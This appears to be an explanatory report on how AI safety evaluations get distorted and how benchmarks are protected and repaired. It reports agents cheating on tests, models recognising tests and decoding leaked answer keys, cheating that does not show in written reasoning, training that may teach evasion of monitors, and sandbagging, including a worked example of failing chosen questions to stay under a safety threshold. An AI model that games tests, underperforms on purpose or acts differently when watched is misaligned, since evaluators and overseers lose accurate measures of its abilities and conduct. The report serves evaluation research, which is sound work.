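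Small changes in a prompt's wording can also greatly change how often models cheat. Phan and colleagues repeated another group's test, which asked agents to beat the best chess programs. No agent can do this through its own play. GPT-6 Astra used a forbidden chess engine in 90% of 20 games, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the prompt instead described a test of chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%.

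Reminders added to the prompts on CheatBench itself produced the following average scores:

| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| To do its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| Not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's score may have fallen because the agent had not originally understood that the shortcuts were off limits. If so, part of its original score reflects a misunderstanding of the rules rather than dishonesty. The score may also have fallen because an explicit ban alerts an agent that someone may be checking, which is why Phan and colleagues prefer to leave the expectation implicit. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A one-line reminder is an easy precaution for a company that deploys these agents, though it would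 not have helped much with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The harness also affects how often a model cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of cases with its developer's own software and 96.6% with a general-purpose harness. Many of the category results are imprecise because they come from only about 20 episodes. A rate of 50% on 20 independent episodes has a 95% margin of error of about ±22 percentage points. Phan and colleagues also stress that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

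### Recognising a test

A model may also infer from the prompt or its surroundings that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It does not necessarily change how the model acts.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the test and sometimes used leaked answers on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder, the model suspected it was being tested, worked out which benchmark it was facing, and decoded the published answer key. Such cases were rare. In the multi-agent version of the test, Anthropic flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. Only two involved test recognition, according to an unsigned Samsen Knowledge summary, *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*. In the other nine, the model had come across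 leaked answers.

Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the model still got eight right. Its overall score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The eight correct answers also show that when a model solves a question improperly, this is weak evidence that it couldn't have solved it properly.

In other studies, researchers ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) did this with 12 models and 13 benchmarks, and reports an AUROC above 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Values reached 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work in an earlier benchmark that the paper cites. With an AUROC of 0.75, a model that misbehaved only when it thought a conversation was real would mistake many tests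 for real use, so evaluators would have a good chance of seeing the misconduct. They would see it much less often at 0.95.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures unprompted mentions of testing separately from the ability to identify a test when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open-weight models, which could tell test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present in the models, but the classifiers might be detecting a difference in style that doesn't affect the models' answers.

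### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognition distorts a score only if it changes conduct. For a test of misconduct, the rate that evaluators observe is:

observed rate = r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₂

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Evaluators will observe a misconduct rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, while users will experience a rate close to 10%. If the model misbehaved 10% of the time whether or not it recognised a test, evaluators would observe 10% even if it recognised every test.

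The evidence on whether the two rates differ is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during alignment training, several of which related to fake or suspicious content. With some of these features suppressed, the model misbehaved more and mentioned much less often that it was being tested. One would expect this if recognising tests had been holding misconduct back, but suppressing a feature can also disrupt other things the model learned in the same training.

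*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews further experiments. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, similar changes had small effects at most. A third experiment altered models' awareness of testing more directly and shifted their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models.

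Some of the disagreement may come from the kind of test a model suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates suspicion of an ability test ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions") from suspicion of a safety test, which probes the model's boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected an ability test. In an invented example, a model complies with 45% of requests when it suspects no test, 65% when it suspects an ability test and 25% when it suspects a safety test. If the two suspicions are equally common, their average is also 45%, so a study that pooled them would find no effect.

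Agents on CheatBench cheated more often in episodes in which they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty (74.6%) than in the others (62.3%). This doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating. An agent that never finds the planted clue has less reason to suspect a trap and less opportunity to cheat, which could explain the correlation by itself.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared handcrafted tests with simulations of ordinary use, and the simulations were much closer to real traffic on its measures of evaluation awareness. Tests for rare, high-stakes dangers are harder to make realistic. AISI's case study notes that a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever someone puts it in charge of something critical. But if the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use, the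 test may still predict how the model would behave there.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Evaluators search this text for signs that a model has recognised a test or cheated, but it is an incomplete record of both. *EvalDetectBench* treats stated recognition as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. It cites work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of it. To study unstated recognition, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained a model to leave a marker when it recognises a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning.

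Changes in test recognition over time are also ambiguous. In one experimental OpenAI training run, signs of test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%. If such signs come from written reasoning, a rise may mean that the model recognised more tests, or only that it wrote more often that it might be being tested.

A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. In AISI's hacking tests, models often cheated without reasoning about it. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they called their actions wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. In one CheatBench episode, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action.

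Attempts to correct the problem could make it harder to detect. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that reinforcement learning may inadvertently teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It also approved of OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. METR might be more concerned if a future model showed much less misconduct, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

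### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging by a model undermines a rule-out, which assumes that evaluators saw the model's best performance. A model might have a reason to sandbag if a high score would lead its developer to retrain or restrict it. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of that ability. Apollo told the model about the incentive, so the result shows that a model can sandbag but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

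A model can appear safe by deliberately failing only some of a test's questions. Suppose a biology test has 200 four-option questions, the model knows 160 of the answers, and the developer treats a score below 50% as safe. If the model chooses a wrong option on 61 of the questions it knows and misses the 40 it doesn't know, it scores 49.5%, which doesn't look unusual.

Cruder sandbagging is easier to catch on a multiple-choice test. Random guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, with a standard error of about 3 points. A model that scored 5% could almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and was avoiding them. A hacking test doesn't allow this check, because a model that can't break into a server and one that deliberately fails to both score zero.

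Evaluators can look for inconsistencies, for example between a model's scores on closely related tests or, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, in its pattern of right and wrong answers. They can also fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions. If its score on different questions then jumps, the model probably had much of the knowledge already, because a few examples could not have taught it a whole subject. But they might have taught it the answer format, so evaluators would need to check that the original errors were not just formatting mistakes. If the score stays low, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been too weak to bring it out.

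Safety training may also make a model answer poorly on dangerous subjects without the model recognising that it is being tested. It would then give ordinary users the same poor answers, so its low score would accurately reflect how the public product behaves. The score would still be a poor basis for releasing the model's weights, since further training might recover the ability.

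## Keeping test items unseen

Hiding test items mainly protects against scores that are too high because the model trained on the items or its developer prepared for them. It does little to prevent sandbagging. Evaluators can hide items to different degrees, replace them over time, or run the test where the developer can't see it.

### Canary strings, withheld answers and held-out sets

The easiest protection to add is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in every file of a public test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the documents that contain it. Researchers can also check whether a model can complete the string, which would suggest that it trained on at least one such document. But developers can choose not to filter their data, and the filter misses any copy of the questions posted without the string.

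Organisers can instead publish the questions and keep the answers on their own server, which scores each submission, so a model can't memorise the answer key from the web. The developer can still pay experts to answer the questions, or work out parts of the key from repeated scores. Organisers can slow the second method by limiting the number of submissions or by revealing less about each score, as the Ladder does. On a refusal test, withholding the answers achieves nothing, and the organisers have to hide the requests themselves, because everyone knows the right response to a request for a nerve-gas recipe.

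A fully held-out set hides both questions and answers. This keeps them off the web, but evaluators still have to show the questions to the model. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with the SAT, an American college entrance exam whose organisers keep questions secret while they are still in use. Students remember only a little of the test, but a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question word for word and could store it. AI benchmarks therefore need stricter secrecy than exams for people.

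### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

Many organisers publish some items and hide the rest. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the AILuminate benchmark needed, and the consortium split them into a practice test and a hidden official test. Each test has 12,000 prompts per language. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice prompts, and MLCommons provides the rest on request.

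insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that when the benchmark launched in December 2024, developers had neither the official prompts nor the evaluator model that marks the replies. Hiding the evaluator matters because a developer with a copy could train a model to get good marks from it.

Having two halves also helps to reveal overfitting. Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of the practice prompts and 96% of the hidden ones. With 12,000 prompts in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. If the organisers split the prompts at random, a difference in difficulty can't explain it either. Finding no gap is less informative, because training on one half of a benchmark can raise scores on both, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with story puzzles.

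Hidden prompts also become less useful over time, so the consortium keeps others in reserve. MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts when statistics show that they no longer distinguish between models, rather than on a fixed date. It cites BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks, which gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks assessed. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to degrade without maintenance.

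Contracted suppliers wrote the first prompts, but MLCommons now wants contributions from its staff, volunteers at member organisations, hired specialists and members of the public who pass a qualification process. This should make the prompts more varied. More people will also have seen some of them, and MLCommons' members include companies that develop AI models.

The test needs the developers' cooperation too. Thousands of harmful requests from an ordinary account would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges special access. The provider therefore knows a test is under way, and a dishonest provider could save the prompts or handle that account's requests differently.

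### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize divides its puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets. It tests leading commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending the tasks to the developers' servers. It requires each provider to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

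The private set is for a competition in which entrants hand in their programs, so no outside company receives the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this set "theoretically free from leakage". However, the best-protected tasks can't test models that run only on their developers' servers, including many of the most capable ones.

In ARC-AGI-2, the version before the puzzle games, each of the three sets has 120 tasks. ARC Prize matched the sets in difficulty using results from more than 400 people and from existing AI systems. It expects a system that has not overfitted to get scores within one percentage point of each other on all three. With only 120 tasks per set, a system's scores could still differ by several points through luck.

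ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak. On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier and more exposed, so scores on them should be higher. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. On ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so a leak of the semi-private games would widen the gap instead.

When outside teams submit their own systems, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the two results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 15-point tolerance allows for the difference in difficulty, but it could also hide a substantial leak.

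ARC Prize also limits how often developers can learn from the test. It tells them not to use its evaluations as a development tool, uses a single run for each result, and spends no more than $10,000 per run. These limits make it harder to tune a model through repeated feedback, but one run is enough to expose every task used in that run.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

Hiding items from the public doesn't help if the developer under test already has them. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. It did not say that OpenAI had paid for the work, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who the sponsor was.

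According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI was still finalising those 50 when it published the clarification, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others.

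The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. He also admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But OpenAI could still have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, which its competitors could not do.

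Epoch AI can look for an unfair advantage by comparing a model's scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250. If the model solves about half of each, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/250) ≈ 7.7 percentage points

A gap would have to reach about 15 points to be convincing, so the comparison could reveal wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a gain of five points. OpenAI could also have had mathematicians solve the 50 problems, since it would have the questions.

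### How quickly a bank of items leaks

Organisers often keep a large bank of items and draw a different sample for each test. Suppose the bank has *N* items, each test uses *n* of them at random, and the developer keeps every item it receives. After *t* tests, the expected share of the bank that the developer has seen is:

exposed share = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵗ

With 200 items per test and a bank of 2,000, each test leaves 90% of the unseen items unseen. If the model solves 95% of exposed items and 70% of the others, its expected score on the next test rises as follows:

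| Tests so far | Share of the bank exposed | Expected score on the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% |
| 1 | 10% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 86% |
| 20 | 88% | 92% |

The model's ability on unseen items stays at 70% throughout. If a regulator required 80% on a test of safe behaviour, the model would pass after about five leaked tests.

An evaluator who records which items each developer has received can detect this. In the eleventh test, about 130 of the 200 items would be old and 70 new. The model would solve 95% of the old items and 70% of the new ones, a difference of more than four standard errors. The evaluator could then report the score on the new items alone.

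The organisers could also avoid repeating items, in which case the same bank would provide ten clean tests and then run out. Random draws can continue indefinitely, but they start to repeat items in the second test. A larger bank helps both methods. With 20,000 items, ten random tests would expose less than 10% of the bank and raise the expected score to only about 72%. But writing and checking ten times as many items is expensive, especially if each one needs a virologist.

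PeerBench, a 2025 proposal, would spread this work across a community of contributors, who would write test items and review each other's. Models would be tested under supervision. The organisers would keep adding items to the bank and publish retired ones, so that outsiders could eventually check the results. The proposal depends on finding enough qualified volunteers and preventing them from passing items to developers.

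### Recent and generated items

Another way to avoid contamination is to use items written after the model was trained. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Such a large difference is hard to explain without memorisation, although the recent problems could have been somewhat harder.

LiveBench is a general benchmark, launched in 2024, whose organisers regularly add and replace questions so that models are less likely to have trained on them. Many of the questions come from recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Software can check the answers without a language model as judge. The questions stay unseen only until developers train new models on data that includes them, and a new competition problem may closely resemble an old one. Evaluators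 must also block web access, or the model may look up the solution.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős evaluation uses problems that nobody had solved, so there was no answer to leak. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. Epoch AI notes that every solution appeared after June 2026, the latest published training cutoff of any model it had tested. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. But a failure is hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance whether a problem is within reach.

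Software flaws provide similar material for tests of cyber offence. An evaluator could ask a model to find a flaw that security researchers discovered after the model's training ended. Biology has fewer items of this kind, because experts have to confirm an answer in the laboratory or agree on it.

Software can also generate fresh items from a template. For a hacking test, it might create a new network for each run, with different addresses, passwords and combinations of known flaws, so that a password from an earlier run would be useless. But if the template always puts the weakest password on the third machine, a model may learn to look there first. The evaluators would also have to check that every generated network can be broken into and that none is much easier than the rest.

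Truong and colleagues give a theoretical reason for such randomness. In economic models of people who adapt to a scoring rule, unpredictability often makes gaming less worthwhile. In one of these models, the organiser announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, so participants have to spread their effort over several measures. This can work better than any fully transparent rule if participants dislike risk and know more than the organiser about what they find easy. On a safety scoreboard, choosing weights at random could stop developers from concentrating on the area with the largest known weight.

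### Making different sets comparable

Replacing items makes scores from different versions of a test harder to compare. Suppose model A scores 91 on last year's refusal test and model B scores 88 on this year's. B may be less safe, or the new prompts may be harder. Exam boards deal with this through equating, which converts scores on different versions of a test to a common scale.

AI evaluators can do this by running the same reference models on both versions. Stored models suit this better than students do, because they retain nothing from the first test. If the reference models average 84 on the old set and 79 on the new one, the simplest correction adds 5 points to every score on the new set. B's 88 becomes 93, which puts it ahead of A.

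This correction breaks down near the top of the scale, where a score of 97 would become 102. Linear equating also adjusts for how widely the scores vary:

old-scale score = old mean + (old spread / new spread) × (new score − new mean)

The spread is the standard deviation of the reference models' scores. If it is 6 points on the old set and 8 on the new one, B's equated score is 84 + 0.75 × (88 − 79), or about 91. A score of 97 on the new set becomes 97.5. With a pass mark of 92, B would pass under the simple correction but fail under the linear one. The organisers therefore need to choose the method before they see B's result.

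The reference models should ideally have open weights, so that evaluators can run them on their own machines without exposing the new items. They should also resemble the models under test. If the new prompts use a trick that works only on weak models, a correction based on weak models will adjust strong models' scores too far in their favour.

Evaluators can instead repeat some old items in the new test as "anchors". If the anchors have leaked, newer models will do well on them, and evaluators will overestimate those models' ability. When the same models do less well on the new items, evaluators will wrongly conclude that these items are unusually hard and adjust the scores upwards.

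Organisers can do this work routinely with a calibrated item bank. They use item response theory to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination on a common scale, then assemble new tests with a similar mix. MLCommons plans to recalculate the balance of difficulty and hazard categories whenever it adds or retires prompts. The estimates also help reveal leaks, because an item that suddenly becomes much easier than comparable items has probably reached the training data.

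### Using fewer items

Shorter tests expose fewer items. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried adaptive selection on six safety benchmarks. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the remaining item that should be most informative.

The researchers estimated the items' properties from one group of models and then ranked ten others. They looked for the smallest number of items that would reproduce the full benchmark's ranking with a correlation of at least 0.90. The last column shows how well the same number of randomly chosen items did.

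| Benchmark | Full size | Items needed with adaptive selection | Correlation with adaptive selection | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology section | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

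Adaptive selection saved at least 80% of the items on the first four benchmarks. On HarmBench it had no advantage over random selection, and on SafetyBench about 556 randomly selected items were enough, while 3,000 adaptively selected ones were not. An evaluator therefore has to test adaptive selection on each benchmark before relying on it there.

Using 20 random items per test instead of 200 from the bank of 2,000 would reduce the share exposed after ten tests from about 65% to about 10%. Adaptive selection exposes items less evenly. Spagliardi and colleagues' procedure starts every model with the same ability estimate, so every model gets the same first item. Models of similar ability then tend to get many of the same items, and the most informative ones leak first. Designers of adaptive exams for people limit how often each question appears, which sacrifices some precision.

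The savings apply to rankings, but a safety case usually needs more. Six prompts can't cover the 314 risk categories in AIR-Bench or show that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. The method also assumes a single safety ability, which the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues contradicts. Spagliardi and colleagues add that an item's estimated properties hold only for the group of models they tested. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful for frequent, short checks during development, with a longer test before release.

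### Blind data and sealed testing

A neutral organisation can hold the items and run the tests itself. NIST (2026) published the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation programme, AITE, on 24 July. Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard with the uncertainty of each score. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST intends to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks.

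The programme's first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them tests whether a model is dangerous, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes the programme as focused on safety. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few datasets may not carry over to new ones. For AI safety, AITE is more useful as an example of how to run a test than as evidence about current systems.

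Giving a model to an outside evaluator exposes the developer's most valuable property, its weights. Sending the prompts to the developer exposes the test. Sealed testing, also called double-blind evaluation, avoids both risks with an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run in the enclave.
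2. A secure chip measures the software and signs the result with a key that nobody can extract. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes this step, which is known as remote attestation.
3. Both sides check the signature to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed software.
4. The developer loads the model's weights, and the evaluator sends encrypted prompts.
5. The model answers inside the enclave, and only the evaluator can decrypt the replies.

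In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a trial of this method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran prompts from AILuminate's reserve, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own. The AILuminate prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that no model had ever processed them. AVERI's staff judged the replies.

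Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in an earlier trial in 2024, but it used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the nonprofit that wrote the software for both trials. In March 2026, NIST's AI centre agreed to work with OpenMined on similar methods (NIST, *Announcement*, 2026).

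The 2026 trial shows that the method works with real secrets on both sides, but only on one type of graphics chip and for a model much smaller than the leading ones. Both sides also have to trust the hardware, and *Attestable Audits* cites several known kinds of attack on enclaves. In the trial, Google supplied the model and owned the cloud service that hosted the enclave, so the evaluators relied on the secure chip to keep Google out.

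Sealed testing also prevents the developer from checking how the evaluator marked the replies. If the evaluator reports that the model helped with 3% of weapons requests, the developer can't tell whether those failures were serious or the result of strict marking. The evaluator could disclose a few failed prompts, but it would then have to retire them. If the model is released publicly, users also need to know that the company is selling the version it put in the enclave. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, but outsiders would need a way to compare it with the product.

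### The costs and limits of secrecy

Fewer people read hidden items, so errors in them can survive for longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, about 19 months after the benchmark was announced. It addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, of which only 12 are public.

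Mathematicians had vetted these problems, so expert review alone did not prevent the errors. Publishing them all would have let many more people check the answers, but it would have ended their use as a hidden test. An evaluator can check some of the answers while keeping the problems private by paying independent experts to solve a random sample without seeing the key. This is expensive when a single problem takes a specialist several days, and each expert could leak the problems they are given.

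Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a test measures what its name suggests. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including the questions, answer key and scoring thresholds, while publishing its design, including the definition of what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They cite the SAT, whose organisers publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, and NIST's long-running face recognition tests, which use hidden images and public reports.

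If the design were public but the items hidden, a biologist could object that a virology test leaves out laboratory technique, but not that question 47 has the wrong answer. Outsiders would therefore have to trust the organisers or an auditor with access to the items. That trust is harder to justify when the organisers sell services to the companies they test. Publicity rules can limit scrutiny further. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results from the test. This stops companies from advertising practice scores as official grades, but it also prevents independent researchers from publishing results that might reveal a problem.

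Even perfect secrecy doesn't stop a developer from preparing for a type of task. If a developer knows that a hidden test consists of single harmful requests in English, it can train its model on thousands of similar requests. The model may then pass without becoming safer in long conversations or in other languages. To detect this, evaluators need to change the kind of task as well as the items, as ARC Prize did when it moved from grid puzzles to games. Equating can't put such different tasks on one scale, so evaluators can no longer measure progress from one version to the next.

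## Checking, repairing and retiring benchmarks

A private benchmark can still contain wrong answers, as FrontierMath did. Some faults become apparent only when models improve. For example, nobody notices that a grader rejects correct solutions until a model produces one. Maintainers therefore have to keep checking a benchmark for as long as anyone relies on its scores.

They can organise this work as a cycle of six steps. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has no established norms for revising or retiring benchmarks, so the triggers below are suggestions.

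| Step | When to do it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect items and graders | Before release, and again when scores stall or strong models keep failing the same items | Find wrong answers, vague instructions and graders that are too strict or too lenient |
| Read transcripts | After any surprising result, such as success on an item that seemed impossible | Find cheating, technical faults and memorised answers |
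| Compare public with fresh items | When models may have trained on the public ones | Detect contamination and overfitting |
| Validate against outcomes | Before using the score for a new kind of decision, and when scores and real results diverge | Check that the score still predicts what matters |
| Publish a new version | When confirmed faults could change a ranking or a pass-or-fail decision | Correct the faults and keep old and new scores apart |
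| Retire the test | When the best models score near the ceiling, or repair costs more than replacement | Stop people from relying on a score that has lost its meaning |

### SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench has publicly gone through most of the cycle of checking, repair and retirement. It tests ordinary software work, but OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so errors in the test can affect safety decisions.

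Each item in SWE-bench comes from a problem that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests check that the model's change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. In the original 2023 version, some tests rejected correct fixes and some descriptions were too vague. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team asked software developers to screen 1,699 problems, three to each problem. In August 2024 they published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, along with the reviewers' annotations (OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of these still had errors.

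By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
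- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reports that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. That figure is the share of the 138 audited problems. It equals 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, though the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362. If those 82 flawed problems always rejected correct work, a model able to do 80% of the tasks would score about 67%. On a test of dangerous ability, an error that large could put a capable model below a safety threshold.

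Auditors who check only failed solutions will find tests that are too strict but miss tests that are too lenient. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) cites research in which stronger tests rejected a fifth of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Auditors therefore need to sample passing solutions as well as failed ones to get an accurate score.

OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorised. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced details of some original fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned it, using information from the software's later release notes. This is strong evidence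 that the models had seen some of the material, though it does not show how many points they gained from it. On 23 February OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder test, *SWE-Bench Pro*, with 1,865 problems, some of which could take a professional days to solve. They published 731 and kept the rest private. People checked every problem. The best model, GPT-5, scored 23.3%.

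The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) reported an audit of 100 random public tasks, carried out with help from Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the feature they were meant to cover. One set of tests required a bug, treating "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of". A reader who later audited the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable, and said the maintainers had not replied to a report about it.

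Scores on the public tasks reached 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed twice. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Engineers, five per task and working separately, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test after five months. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

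In October, the benchmark's owner, Scale AI, published a repaired version with the AI company Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours, about two hours per task, reviewing 200 tasks that the final round of automated checks had flagged. If the instructions left out something the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions. The engineers did not rewrite tests to match the instructions, because that would have changed what the benchmark measures.

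The team read the transcripts and found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. The team also reran those tasks with internet access blocked, and the model solved only 237 of them, about a third fewer.

Estimates of how many tasks were faulty depend heavily on what reviewers count as a fault. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of coding agents, excluded only tasks with published evidence of a fault. According to Dan and colleagues, a separate repair called SWE-Bench Pro Verified revised tasks that users or outside auditors had reported.

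| Review | Tasks affected, out of 731 | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 102 (14%) | Revised after reports of faults |
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 (15%) | Excluded because of published evidence |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 (27%) | Judged broken |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 (34%) | Judged broken |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 (66%) | Repaired or removed for any reason |

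In 228 of the 480 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files or a note about the test environment, so the highest figure does not mean that two-thirds of the old scores were wrong.

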